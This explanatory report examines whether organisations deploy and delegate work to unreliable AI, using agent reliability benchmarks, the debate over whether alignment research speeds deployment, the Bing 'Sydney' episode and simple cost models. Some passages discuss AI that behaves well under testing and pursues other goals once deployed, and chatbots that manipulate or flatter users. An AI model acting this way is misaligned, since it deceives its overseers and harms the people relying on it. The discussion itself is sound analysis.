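# Whether unreliable AI systems get deployed anyway despite their flaws

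## The claim and why it matters

In autumn 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Reporters who tested it in 2024 found that it told businesses they could do illegal things, such as take a cut of their workers' tips. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city added disclaimers but didn't take the chatbot down until early 2026, after a new mayor had looked for budget savings.

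Cases like this motivate the general claim that firms and governments will hand work to AI whether or not it is reliable. If the claim is right, making AI more trustworthy has almost no downside, because about the same amount of work goes to machines and less of it goes wrong. People who doubt the claim think unreliability is limiting AI deployment, in which case every gain in trustworthiness also moves more work and power to machines. Alignment researchers disagree about which of these effects their own work has.

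In this report, deployment means putting an AI system into real use, whether or not a person checks its output. Delegation means letting the system do a task or make a decision that a person would otherwise do or make, and it comes in degrees. A clinic where a doctor reads every AI-drafted letter before it goes out has deployed the drafting system but delegated little to it. If the doctor stops reading the letters, the clinic delegates more, even though the software is the same. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) presents as fact. Intent alignment means that an AI is trying to do what its operator wants, which is how Paul Christiano defines alignment in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018).

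Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small handovers of work and decisions to AI, rather than a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served people partly because they needed people's labour and thought, and that this need weakens as machines replace both. They expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to firms that do not. They think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop this, because the pressure comes from competition between institutions. But their mechanism depends on AI being good at the work, since firms delegate because the machines decide better and faster. It does not require anyone to delegate to bad AI, and on its face it predicts more delegation as AI improves.

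### What reliability consists of

Most tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database) report one number, the share of tasks the agent gets right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, think this number hides much of what an engineer in aviation or nuclear power would want to know. They split reliability into four dimensions:

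- Consistency: whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: how well it copes when a tool times out, a database returns its fields in another order, or a customer words the request differently.
- Predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence tells a user which answers to trust.
- Safety, in a narrow sense: how often the agent breaks its operating rules, and how bad the consequences are when it does.

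Average accuracy doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same requests each time. Suppose two agents each handle the same hundred kinds of request every day, and each gets 90% of them right. Agent A always fails on the same ten. Agent B has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any request, so its mistakes vary from day to day. A's owner soon learns which ten requests to send to staff and can leave the other ninety to the agent, while B's owner has to check all hundred. Over five days, A gets ninety of the requests right every time, but B gets only about 59 right on all five days (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

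The consistency score in the Princeton study reflects this difference. It is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate over repeated runs of a task. For each task, this value is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in exactly half the runs. Agent A scores 1, and Agent B, with *p* = 0.9 on every task, scores 0.64.

B is preferable to A when answers are easy to check and retrying does no harm, because a second attempt will usually fix B's mistake but never A's. B loses this advantage on tasks like issuing refunds, where the agent can't make several attempts and keep the best one.

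### How far reliability has improved

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing and work with files. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, after dropping 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of one in five, changed data formats, and asked each agent afterwards how confident it was.

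Accuracy rose steadily over the period. Overall reliability, the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. This mean excludes safety, which is reported separately because an average could hide rare disasters. Newer models are much better calibrated, so their stated confidence is closer to their average success rate, and they break fewer rules. But on GAIA their confidence is no better an indicator of which tasks they will fail, and smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the update notes to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the same team reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, though all the newly added models were noticeably more accurate.

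The size of the lag depends a good deal on the choice of formula. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87, but the reliability scale has a high floor. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen, because it fails nearly every time and so gets consistent results. The team also had to correct the outcome consistency score after the preprint, in which any task with mixed results counted as zero. The more modest claim that reliability does not always track accuracy still holds despite these problems.

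Tests of newer models support this. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, insurance claims and requests for IT access. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts but got only 47.5% of the tasks right all 20 times. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 succeeded on 57.4% of attempts but got only 17.6% of the tasks right every time. The two models were therefore 9 points apart on average success but 30 points apart on succeeding every time. Kimi-K3's failures were scattered across tasks, more like agent B's than agent A's. In software engineering, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were statistically tied on average score over 100 tasks. Astra earned full marks on all five runs for 15 tasks, compared with 9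 for Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra.

Other results suggest that stronger models are also more consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested models on 467 tasks that involve long chains of dependent requests to other software. When a task counted as solved only if all five runs passed, the leading models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 points, while the score of the small model GPT-5.4 mini fell by 26.3. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), a test of fault diagnosis, a weaker model solved 32–36% of cases only some of the time, compared with 7–8% for a stronger model. The share solved at least once was only 2–7 points higher for the stronger model. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, models' ranks for single-attempt accuracy also closely matched their ranks for success on all five attempts (a correlation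 of 0.90).

Robustness looks worse. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that the five best models solved 92.9% of tasks in their plain form and 46.3% after testers added hazards. Their scores fell by nearly twice as many points as those of the five weakest models.

So the lag in the Princeton study is not inevitable. The best models now repeat their successes nearly every time on some structured work, but not on other work or when their environment behaves unexpectedly. The claim about deployment therefore needs to specify in what respect a system is "more reliable". An organisation might be indifferent to two extra points of average accuracy but care a great deal about whether it can predict which cases will go wrong.

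### Three readings of the claim

The claim that unreliable AI "gets deployed anyway" has at least three meanings, and people mix them up. The existence reading is that organisations deploy some systems with known flaws. The persistence reading is that a deployed system stays in use after its flaws become known. The insensitivity reading, which is much stronger, is that people would delegate about as much to AI if it were more reliable or less reliable than it is.

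| Reading | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | One organisation that puts or keeps a system in use while knowing of its flaws | Only a complete absence of such cases |
| Persistence | Systems that keep the same scope long after their errors are public | Frequent rollback, meaning that organisations withdraw or restrict systems once errors come out |
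| Insensitivity | Reliability changes, other things stay equal, and people hand over about as much work as before | Under the same conditions, people hand over clearly more work to the more reliable system, or clearly less to the worse one |

New York's chatbot is enough to show that some unreliable AI systems get deployed despite their flaws. It counts as an example at least from the point in 2024 when the mayor's office knew about the errors and left it running. Hardly anyone would deny this limited version of the claim anyway, since most software goes into use with known faults.

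It also leaves open whether better alignment would increase delegation. Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims a day and lets an AI system that gets 10% of claims wrong decide 300 of them. If the system got only 4% wrong, the insurer would let it decide 700. The existence reading is true of this insurer because it uses a flawed system, but the insensitivity reading is false because the insurer would delegate more to a better one. The better system would make 28 mistakes a day, barely fewer than the current 30, because it would decide more than twice as many claims. If the insurer let it decide only 300, it would make 12. People who worry about wrongly refused claims and people who worry about gradual disempowerment will both want to know which kind of insurer is typical, and only evidence on the insensitivity reading can show that.

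Continued use of a flawed system is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks. An organisation may keep a bad system because it has already paid for it, because withdrawing it would be embarrassing, or because nobody is checking, and the same organisation might still give far more work to a good one. Cases are also hard to classify. The Markup reported that New York kept its chatbot but appeared to narrow the range of questions it would answer, which counts as both continued use and a partial rollback.

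### Comparing two worlds

A proper test of the insensitivity reading would compare how much work people hand over to AI in two worlds that differ only in how reliable AI is. Prices, laws, competitors and the range of tasks AI can attempt would be the same in both. Nobody can observe both worlds, so all the available evidence is indirect.

Comparing one year with another is a poor way to tell whether organisations deploy AI agents despite their unreliability. They have deployed more and more agents while reliability, on the Princeton measure, has improved only a little. But accuracy rose a lot over the same period, and the growth in use could have come from that, from lower prices, or from people getting used to the tools, even if organisations care about reliability. What people say is not much better evidence, because people can worry about unreliability and still use AI. In an Anthropic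 study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

The comparison also only works if reliability differs across all vendors' models. If one vendor's model improves, its new customers may just be its rivals' old ones, and total delegation stays the same. Deployers can also only act on the reliability they perceive. If they can't measure an improvement, they won't respond to it at first, so the two worlds will look alike for a while.

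The answer also depends on whether we count deployment or delegation, meaning letting a system work unchecked. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a programmer reviews the output before it takes effect. They call reliability a hard prerequisite for customer-service bots and other unattended systems, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. If deployers think this way, reliability could have little effect on whether they deploy a system and a large effect on whether they delegate to it. A firm would buy the tool whether it was more or less reliable, but would stop checking its work only if it was more reliable. The prerequisite is a view about what deployers ought to require, however, and New York released its chatbot to the public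 without meeting any such requirement.

### Honest error and misaligned behaviour

An AI system can do the wrong thing while trying to do the right one. Christiano gives the example of an assistant that believes its employer likes apples and buys some, when the employer in fact prefers oranges. The assistant has made an error but is still aligned. Teaching it more about the employer's tastes would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that a system is misaligned if it is not trying to do what its users want. Rabanser and colleagues, who leave misaligned goals out of their measurements, warn that an agent can also be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user does not share.

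The two kinds of failure may not deter deployers equally. An organisation can count honest errors, estimate the harm they do and check a sample of the output. The harm from misaligned behaviour is harder to estimate, because a system that works against its operator may behave well when someone is looking. That could make misalignment the stronger deterrent. For example, a bank that accepts a 5% error rate might refuse to use a system that had once concealed something from it. But misalignment could also be the weaker deterrent, because deployers can't react to behaviour that never shows up in ordinary use.

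Errors and misaligned behaviour can also be hard to tell apart from outside. When New York's chatbot suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, it was almost certainly an error, but the text would have been the same if the chatbot had been misaligned. A finding about whether hallucinations deter organisations therefore cannot simply be applied to alignment. Research that improves a system's goals may leave its error rate unchanged, and a deployer who watches only the error rate would then see no reason to give the system more work.

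## Does alignment research speed up the use of AI?

Alignment researchers have argued since at least 2020 about whether making AI behave better also removes a reason to go slowly with it. Much of their argument is about how soon AI will become powerful, which is easily confused with the separate question of how much work people hand to AI of a given quality.

### The case that it does

The computer scientists Critch and Krueger (2020) warned that alignment research could speed up the use of AI in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which examines the possible side effects of 29 research directions. Most alignment research is about improving what they call "single/single delegation", in which one person or institution hands work to one AI system. If several competing institutions were each close to building AI so powerful that humanity couldn't stop it, better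 methods of single/single delegation might make each of them more willing to deploy it, which would make an unsafe race worse.

Critch and Krueger argue that once one user can direct one powerful system, other people will want a share of the control, the creators will want to sell copies, and rival groups will want to build their own. Many people and systems then interact in ways that the designers never studied. Critch and Krueger compare this with the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing firms' use of trading algorithms. So a method can be sound and useful to later researchers but still do harm if somebody puts it into products too early. They list the race as something that might happen and should be avoided, and say they aren't forecasting it. They also call alignment the first and simplest prerequisite for bringing highly intelligent AI into society,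 so they weren't asking anyone to stop working on it.

Critch went further in a separate overview the same year, in which he scored research areas by how much they help to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He gave 1 out of 10 to both robustness under changed conditions and preference learning, which teaches AI systems what people want. He reasoned that tech companies have plenty of incentive to work on robustness because they need it before they can roll out products. He also argued that progress in alignment brings forward the rollout of powerful systems and leaves less time to negotiate treaties on their use. He gave 8 out of 10 to interpretability, which tries to make an AI system's reasoning understandable to people, although he expected that it too would become a bottleneck for many companies' products.

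If companies will pay for well-behaved AI whatever outside researchers do, an outside researcher who works on it changes very little, for better or worse. This is in tension with the worry that alignment research speeds up the use of AI, which only makes sense if the researcher delivers something that companies would otherwise have got later.

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that alignment research speeds up the use of AI. He calls it "market-supplied safety", meaning safety that AI companies pay for because it makes their products acceptable to customers, governments and the press. He grants that it reduces some risks, but his main fear is that very capable AI would give its users destructive power, such as the ability to design a pandemic virus. He thinks aligning individual systems does little about this because other people will build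 or modify systems without the same restraints. In his view, alignment then mostly makes AI easier to sell, and dangerous capabilities arrive before institutions are ready.

In 2023 he had illustrated this with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day after users got it to post racist messages. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he wrote, AI would still be a minor news story. He also compared alignment techniques to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Without that mechanism, he argued, bombs would explode at random, so nobody would build them and there would be no nuclear threat.

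The bomb is an extreme case, because one that goes off at random kills its owner. A chatbot that misinforms a customer harms its owner much less, and sometimes not at all. The comparison works best for AI whose failures would harm the organisation that deploys it, and it hardly applies to a city agency whose chatbot gives shopkeepers bad legal advice. Nielsen was torn about whether people should give up practical alignment work, because he also thought that researchers make the most progress when they work on real systems.

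### Christiano's reply

Nielsen's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, defended that work in 2023.

He first argued that RLHF mattered little to revenue at that point, because simpler methods got most of the same result. A developer can ask people to write good answers and train the model to imitate them, and can patch the most obvious faults in cruder ways. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but by then companies would have had ample reason to develop it themselves. When critics pressed him on ChatGPT, he said that the OpenAI team he believed had built it, under John Schulman, would pretty obviously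 have used RLHF or something equally good without him. More generally, safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI and aren't trying to speed it up, so he thought any progress they cause by accident should be a small part of the total.

Christiano then argued that this kind of delay would help less than it seems to. If developers leave their models hard to use, the public underestimates what the models can do, and investment stays lower until people discover those abilities and it jumps. He would rather have steady growth than a late jump. He also expected most of the effective safety work to come when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous kind, so a year of delay early on is worth less than a year later. He compared keeping AI bad at doing what people want, in order to slow it down, to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay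 painful and voters resist new ones.

He made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Very little of this implies that people will use unreliable AI anyway. Training a model on good examples can also make it behave well. Christiano's point about revenue was that companies would have had well-behaved chatbots without RLHF, which is compatible with customers caring a great deal about behaviour. The insurer in the earlier example would raise the number of claims its AI system decides from 300 a day to 700 if the error rate fell from 10% to 4%. Suppose a new alignment method achieves 4%, but a cruder fix that the vendor would have found anyway achieves 5%, which is enough for the insurer to let the system decide 650 claims a day. The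 insurer is very sensitive to errors, yet the new method accounts for only 50 of the 400 extra claims.

The argument about delay is weaker because it depends on the extra time being mostly wasted. Critch wants that time for treaties and Nielsen wants it for institutions outside the AI companies, and neither obviously has to wait for more powerful models. But governments may not pursue treaties until they see something alarming, in which case hiding AI's abilities from the public would delay the treaties too.

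### How many weeks ChatGPT was worth

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano in the discussion that followed. He thought RLHF was about the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. He believed ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to access and built for conversation, and because the public hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

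Habryka and Christiano both estimated how much the release of ChatGPT had hastened artificial general intelligence (AI that can do more or less any intellectual work). Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023, counted broadly, was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be 2–5% of it. Christiano thought that an increase of this size might bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, he estimated that general AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka believed that the $10 billion was three to five times as effective at hastening general AI as ordinary AI investment, and he saw some chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more than one would expect from the investment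 figures.

Those estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, not for RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations instead of using RLHF, so in his view RLHF's share is small.

None of these figures is based on measurement, and both men said they were guessing. Still, two well-informed people who disagreed sharply about whether this work was harmful ended up arguing over a few weeks or a few months, and Habryka remarked that their estimates weren't enormously far apart. Weeks may also be the wrong unit. Habryka was at least as worried that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the field and made regulation harder, and a count of weeks leaves out those effects.

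### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft provided something close to a test when it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In some conversations the chatbot called itself Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity, and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations, and newspapers reported on them.

Habryka thought this settled a good part of the argument. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that Microsoft trained its chatbot, Sydney, without RLHF, using the next best method. If so, Sydney showed the result of skipping RLHF, which Habryka judged commercially unviable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. For example, Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while earlier models that other developers had trained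 without RLHF did not. Habryka found this plausible but doubted it, and offered to bet that more training on examples, without RLHF, would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

Microsoft acted as if the product were still viable. It kept the chatbot running but limited conversations to five exchanges, because the chatbot tended to go wrong in long ones, and it began to relax the limit within days. The release of a chatbot with such serious faults supports the existence reading of the claim that unreliable AI gets deployed anyway. Its continued use after the faults were widely reported also supports the persistence reading, for at least a short period.

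But the same facts also fit the view that unreliability holds AI back. Microsoft partly rolled back its product by cutting the kind of use in which the fault appeared. Kulveit and colleagues report that other models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, fall into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting, and that commercial vendors now usually modify their public models to prevent it. This effort suggests that the behaviour matters to customers.

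Microsoft dropped Tay within a day in 2016 but kept Sydney, its Bing chatbot, in 2023. Tay was an experiment that did little except chat, while Sydney answered search queries and was Microsoft's best chance in years to take business from Google. Perhaps companies tolerate more misbehaviour when a product is worth more to them. If that is right, Nielsen's remark about a ChatGPT that behaved like Tay is too strong, since a capable chatbot that misbehaved might still have found a large market. Behaviour would still matter, but enough usefulness could outweigh it.

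Nobody can observe how many people would have used a polite Bing chatbot launched on the same day. Chatting with a search engine also involves very little delegation, since the user reads every answer and decides what to do with it.

### Faults that deployers can see and faults they can't

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took a position between the two sides in a 2022 analysis of whether AI might seek power against its makers' wishes. He started by assuming that people normally adjust their use of a technology to how safe it is. If engineers couldn't build planes that stayed in the air, people wouldn't fly, so we wouldn't see constant crashes. Likewise, if nobody can give a house-cleaning robot the right goals, we should expect companies to struggle to make a profitable one, rather than many robots killing people's cats. Failures can also be expensive for the company responsible. The 737 MAX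 crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and more in cancelled orders.

Carlsmith was less worried about AI that misbehaves too openly to be useful than about systems that do what people want when it suits them, including during testing, and pursue something else once they have the opportunity. Such a system looks attractive to deploy. The people deciding may not know about the problem, may expect to contain it, or may expect to profit before it matters. They may also fear that a competitor will go first. Since most of the harm from a disaster would fall on others, a decision-maker who cares mainly about profit or power will accept more risk than society would.

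On this account, deployers respond to behaviour they can see, so Critch and Nielsen are right that improving it will lead to more use. Deployers don't respond to hidden misalignment, so fixing that would make AI safer without increasing its use. Carlsmith's distinction also means that alignment research can either increase or reduce deployment. Training that makes a model pleasant and cooperative without changing its underlying goals would increase deployment and leave the worst danger in place. A tool that reveals that a model is deceiving its operator would give the operator a reason not to deploy it. Critch and Krueger had a similar concern that methods that work on today's systems but fail on much stronger ones could create a false sense of security later. They also warned that tools for seeing inside a model might let engineers build more complicated systems than they could otherwise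 manage.

The distinction is less clear in practice. A company that has read about deceptive AI may delay deploying a system because it fears faults that nobody has found in it. Research that rules out those faults would then make the company more willing to deploy. A company can also know that its tests are poor and deploy anyway.

### Whether trustworthy AI gets more of the work

Besides competition between firms, Kulveit and colleagues name three incentives to adopt AI that have less to do with reliability. AI is cheap to scale, since a company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while each human expert takes years to train. It is also lightly regulated, whereas employers of people must deal with minimum wages, safety rules, social security contributions and income tax. And once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop investing in the human skills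 for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

Reliability affects these three in different ways. Cheap copying is worth less if every copy makes the same mistakes. A firm saves on taxes and wages whether the system is good or bad, so it could be tempted to replace a good employee with a somewhat worse machine. The loss of human skills may matter most over time. If firms stop training junior staff because they expect AI to do the work, ten years later they may have to use the AI even if it is worse than they hoped. The paper also suggests that AI companions, tutors and therapists will spread because they are abundant, even where each conversation is worse than one with a person. These are arguments about incentives, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how large those incentives are.

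A critical reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people will hand nearly all work and decisions to AI but disputes that this is bad. It argues that aligned AI could make better decisions than people do, and that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Capital owners would still receive the income, and truthful AI advisers could warn them if they were about to lose their power. The reply therefore argues that the threat mostly depends on misalignment. It guesses that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. It also asks for concrete evidence that competition is strong enough to make the leaders of a few governments and companies give up control against their own interests.

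These are self-described rough notes from a couple of days' work, but they show that someone can agree that alignment increases delegation and still favour it. The important question is then whether the AI is really aligned or only appears to be. The notes also describe a scenario in which competition favours AI that is misaligned, though not power-seeking, and customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down risks. People then delegate more and more to AI that doesn't deserve their trust, and making a system more truthful could drive customers away.

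Recent work on individual users mostly supports the view that trust leads to delegation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who believed more strongly that an AI would be correct were substantially more likely to let it decide. The effect was strongest for grammar questions and much weaker for questions about images, probably because people were already delegating most of those. This suggests that reliability could matter a lot while people are hesitant to delegate and much less once they are used to it.

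In *DoubleAgents* (2025), people used an agent for coordination work such as fitting participants into time slots, and their average comfort with letting it do the planning rose from about 5 to about 6.5 on a seven-point scale. One user described intervening a lot at first and expecting to let the agent act alone once it had shown that it was consistently right. Before-and-after ratings can't show how much of this rise came from the agent's predictability and how much from familiarity, and greater comfort doesn't necessarily mean more delegation. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports from earlier research that subjective trust is a main driver of delegation, but that the trust people report can differ from their actual reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites findings that willingness to delegate also depends on the task, its perceived risks and how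 much control the user keeps, and that people may be particularly reluctant to delegate moral decisions.

According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a rational person whose values differ from an AI's should be willing to hand it every kind of decision only if it is very nearly perfectly aligned. Actual users may accept much weaker alignment. None of this work deals with the situation Kulveit and colleagues consider, in which a firm's rivals have already automated.

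### The premise in dispute

Hardly anyone in this debate denies that, other things equal, people would rather give work to AI that behaves well. They disagree about whether, without alignment research, AI products would have stayed visibly unreliable enough, for long enough, that people would have kept a substantial amount of work away from them. Nielsen and Habryka think they would have, and Critch's worry about hastened rollout depends on this being true. Christiano disagrees because he thinks companies would soon have made their products behave by other means. Those who hold the insensitivity reading disagree because they think people would have handed over about as much work even if the products had stayed unreliable.

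## Models of the decision to deploy

Whether people would have kept work away from unreliable AI depends partly on how much its mistakes harm the people who decide. In a simple model of that decision, both sides of the dispute can be right about different kinds of work.

### The error rate a deployer will accept

Suppose an organisation can give a task either to a person or to an AI system. The AI saves *s* dollars per task but makes a mistake in a share *e* of tasks, on top of the mistakes a person would have made. Each mistake does *L* dollars of damage on average. The organisation bears a share *b* of that damage, and customers, citizens or other people bear the rest. If it cares only about its own costs, it deploys the AI when

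*s* > *e* × *L* × *b*.

The highest error rate it will accept is therefore *s* / (*L* × *b*). Society gains only if the saving exceeds all the damage, which happens when *e* is below *s* / *L*.

Here are two invented cases. A parcel company considers letting AI answer complaints. This would save $4 per complaint, and a wrong answer would do $100 of damage, of which the company would bear 20%. It will deploy the AI at any error rate below 20%, although society gains only below 4%. Now suppose the vendor cuts the error rate from 15% to 5%. The company uses the AI before and after the improvement, and the damage falls from $15 to $5 per complaint. This is what the insensitivity reading predicts: less harm, and no more delegation. (At 5%, the damage is still larger than the saving, so society would still be slightly better off with people answering.)

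A pharmacy chain considers letting AI check prescriptions. This would save $4 per prescription, but each mistake would do $1,000 of damage, and the chain would bear half of it. The chain therefore deploys the AI only if its error rate is below 0.8%. It refuses a system with 5% errors and deploys one with 0.5%, so the improvement in reliability moves work to the machine. The improvement also leaves society worse off, because the AI now does an average of $5 of damage per prescription and saves only $4. The chain still gains, because it pays only $2.50 of the $5. If the vendor got the error rate down to 0.3%, society would gain too.

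How much more work deployers delegate when AI becomes more reliable thus depends on how many tasks have thresholds between the old error rate and the new one. If half of an economy's tasks were like the parcel company's and half like the pharmacy's, cutting errors from 15% to 5% would move no work to AI, but cutting them further to 0.5% would double AI's share. Someone who studied only the first cut would wrongly conclude that deployers don't care about reliability.

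A deployer would be indifferent to reliability at every level only if *s* exceeded *L* × *b*, so that even a system that was always wrong would be profitable. The parcel company would meet this condition only if it bore less than 4% of the damage.

In this model, the organisation knows the error rate, cares only about the average cost, and hands over either all of a task or none of it. An organisation that underestimates the error rate may deploy a system whose true rate is above its threshold. If it gives a rare disaster more weight than the disaster adds to the average cost, it may refuse a system whose error rate is well below the threshold.

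### Who pays for mistakes

The deployer's share of the damage depends on the law, its contracts and its customers. If courts made the parcel company bear half of the damage instead of a fifth, its threshold would fall from 20% to 8%. It would then refuse the system with 15% errors but still deploy the one with 5%, so reliability would start to affect its decision. If the company bore all the damage, its threshold would be 4% and it would refuse both systems.

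Reputation can have the same effect if customers notice mistakes and can go elsewhere. People who receive parcels often didn't choose the carrier, so it may lose little business by angering them. Public agencies have even less to fear, and some have left people they wrongly penalised without compensation for years.

Liability also requires tracing the damage to whoever caused it, which is hard with AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that places a harmful order forty times before anyone checks, because of something on a vendor's web page. The page, the software that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the permission to place orders and the infrequent reviews all contributed. Without a record of how each step led to the next, a court can't divide responsibility for the damage among the parties, and the deployer's share may stay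 low regardless of the law.

Stricter liability doesn't always reduce the use of AI, because it can also lead developers to make better products. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models a firm that chooses how accurate to make a medical AI and a physician who chooses which patients to use it for. In some scenarios, raising liability from a low level makes the physician use the AI for fewer patients in one group, because she fears the consequences of its errors. Past a certain point, raising it further makes her use the AI for more of them, because the firm has improved its accuracy enough to outweigh her added liability. In the threshold model, this corresponds to a rise in *b* that also lowers *e*. The paper proves that this can happen but doesn't establish how often it does.

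### Competition

An organisation that holds back may lose business to rivals that don't. Call this loss *c* dollars per task. The organisation then deploys when *s* + *c* > *e* × *L* × *b*. With *c* = $2, both thresholds rise by half:

| Invented case | Society gains below | Organisation deploys below | With a $2 penalty for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel company (*s* = $4, *L* = $100, *b* = 0.2) | 4% | 20% | 30% |
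| Pharmacy chain (*s* = $4, *L* = $1,000, *b* = 0.5) | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Competition leads firms to accept less reliable systems, but reliability still matters. The pharmacy chain would still refuse a system with a 5% error rate unless the penalty exceeded $21 per prescription, more than five times what the AI saves. Competition will force firms to adopt AI regardless of its quality only if such penalties are common or firms bear very little of the damage.

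The penalty also depends on reliability. A rival whose AI keeps making mistakes may not win many customers, and a firm might even gain business by holding back. If staying with human staff brought the parcel company $2 of extra business per complaint, its threshold would fall from 20% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about firms that lose out by insisting on human oversight depends on *c* being large, which is most likely when rivals' AI is good.

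### "So-so" automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe some automation as "so-so", meaning that it is good enough for firms to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers it replaces. Their examples include self-checkout tills and automated telephone helplines. In their model, firms produce goods by completing many tasks, and assign each task to workers or machines, whichever costs less. Automation reduces demand for labour by taking tasks away from workers, but it also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks. The gain from cheaper production can make up for the lost tasks if machines are much cheaper than workers, but if they are only slightly cheaper, workers lose the tasks and hardly anyone gains much.

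In so-so automation, a firm adopts a mediocre system to save money, even though the work doesn't improve. The parcel company's system, with its 15% error rate, is an example. On each complaint, the company saves $4 and bears $3 of damage, so it gains $1, while its customers bear $12 of damage. Its staff also lose the work.

Taxes can widen the gap between what the company saves and what society saves. If $3 of the company's $4 saving came from not paying payroll taxes, society would save only $1. Deployment would then benefit society only if the error rate were below 1%, though the company would still benefit at any rate below 20%.

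This kind of automation is good evidence only for the existence reading, though people sometimes cite it to show that quality doesn't matter to firms. A firm that gains very little from a machine is close to not using it. The parcel company would drop its system if errors rose from 15% to just over 20%, or if a court made it bear 27% of the damage instead of 20%. Reliability has little effect on deployment when the firm's private gain is large, and even a poor system can produce a large gain if other people bear nearly all the damage.

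### Paying someone to check

So far the organisation has had to choose between a person and an unsupervised AI. Suppose the parcel company can also pay someone $2 per complaint to read the AI's answers and correct every mistake. At an error rate of 15%, unchecked mistakes would cost the company $3 per complaint, so it pays for the checks. At 5%, they would cost it $1, so it stops paying for checks. The company deploys the AI in both cases, but it leaves the more accurate system unchecked, and the combined damage from mistakes to customers and the company rises from nothing to $5 per complaint.

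If the pharmacy chain could have prescriptions checked as cheaply, it too would deploy a system with a 5% error rate and keep the checker. Wherever checking is cheap, reliability affects delegation much more than deployment, which fits Rabanser and colleagues' view of coding assistants. Where checking costs more than the AI saves, the organisation must again choose between a person and an unsupervised AI.

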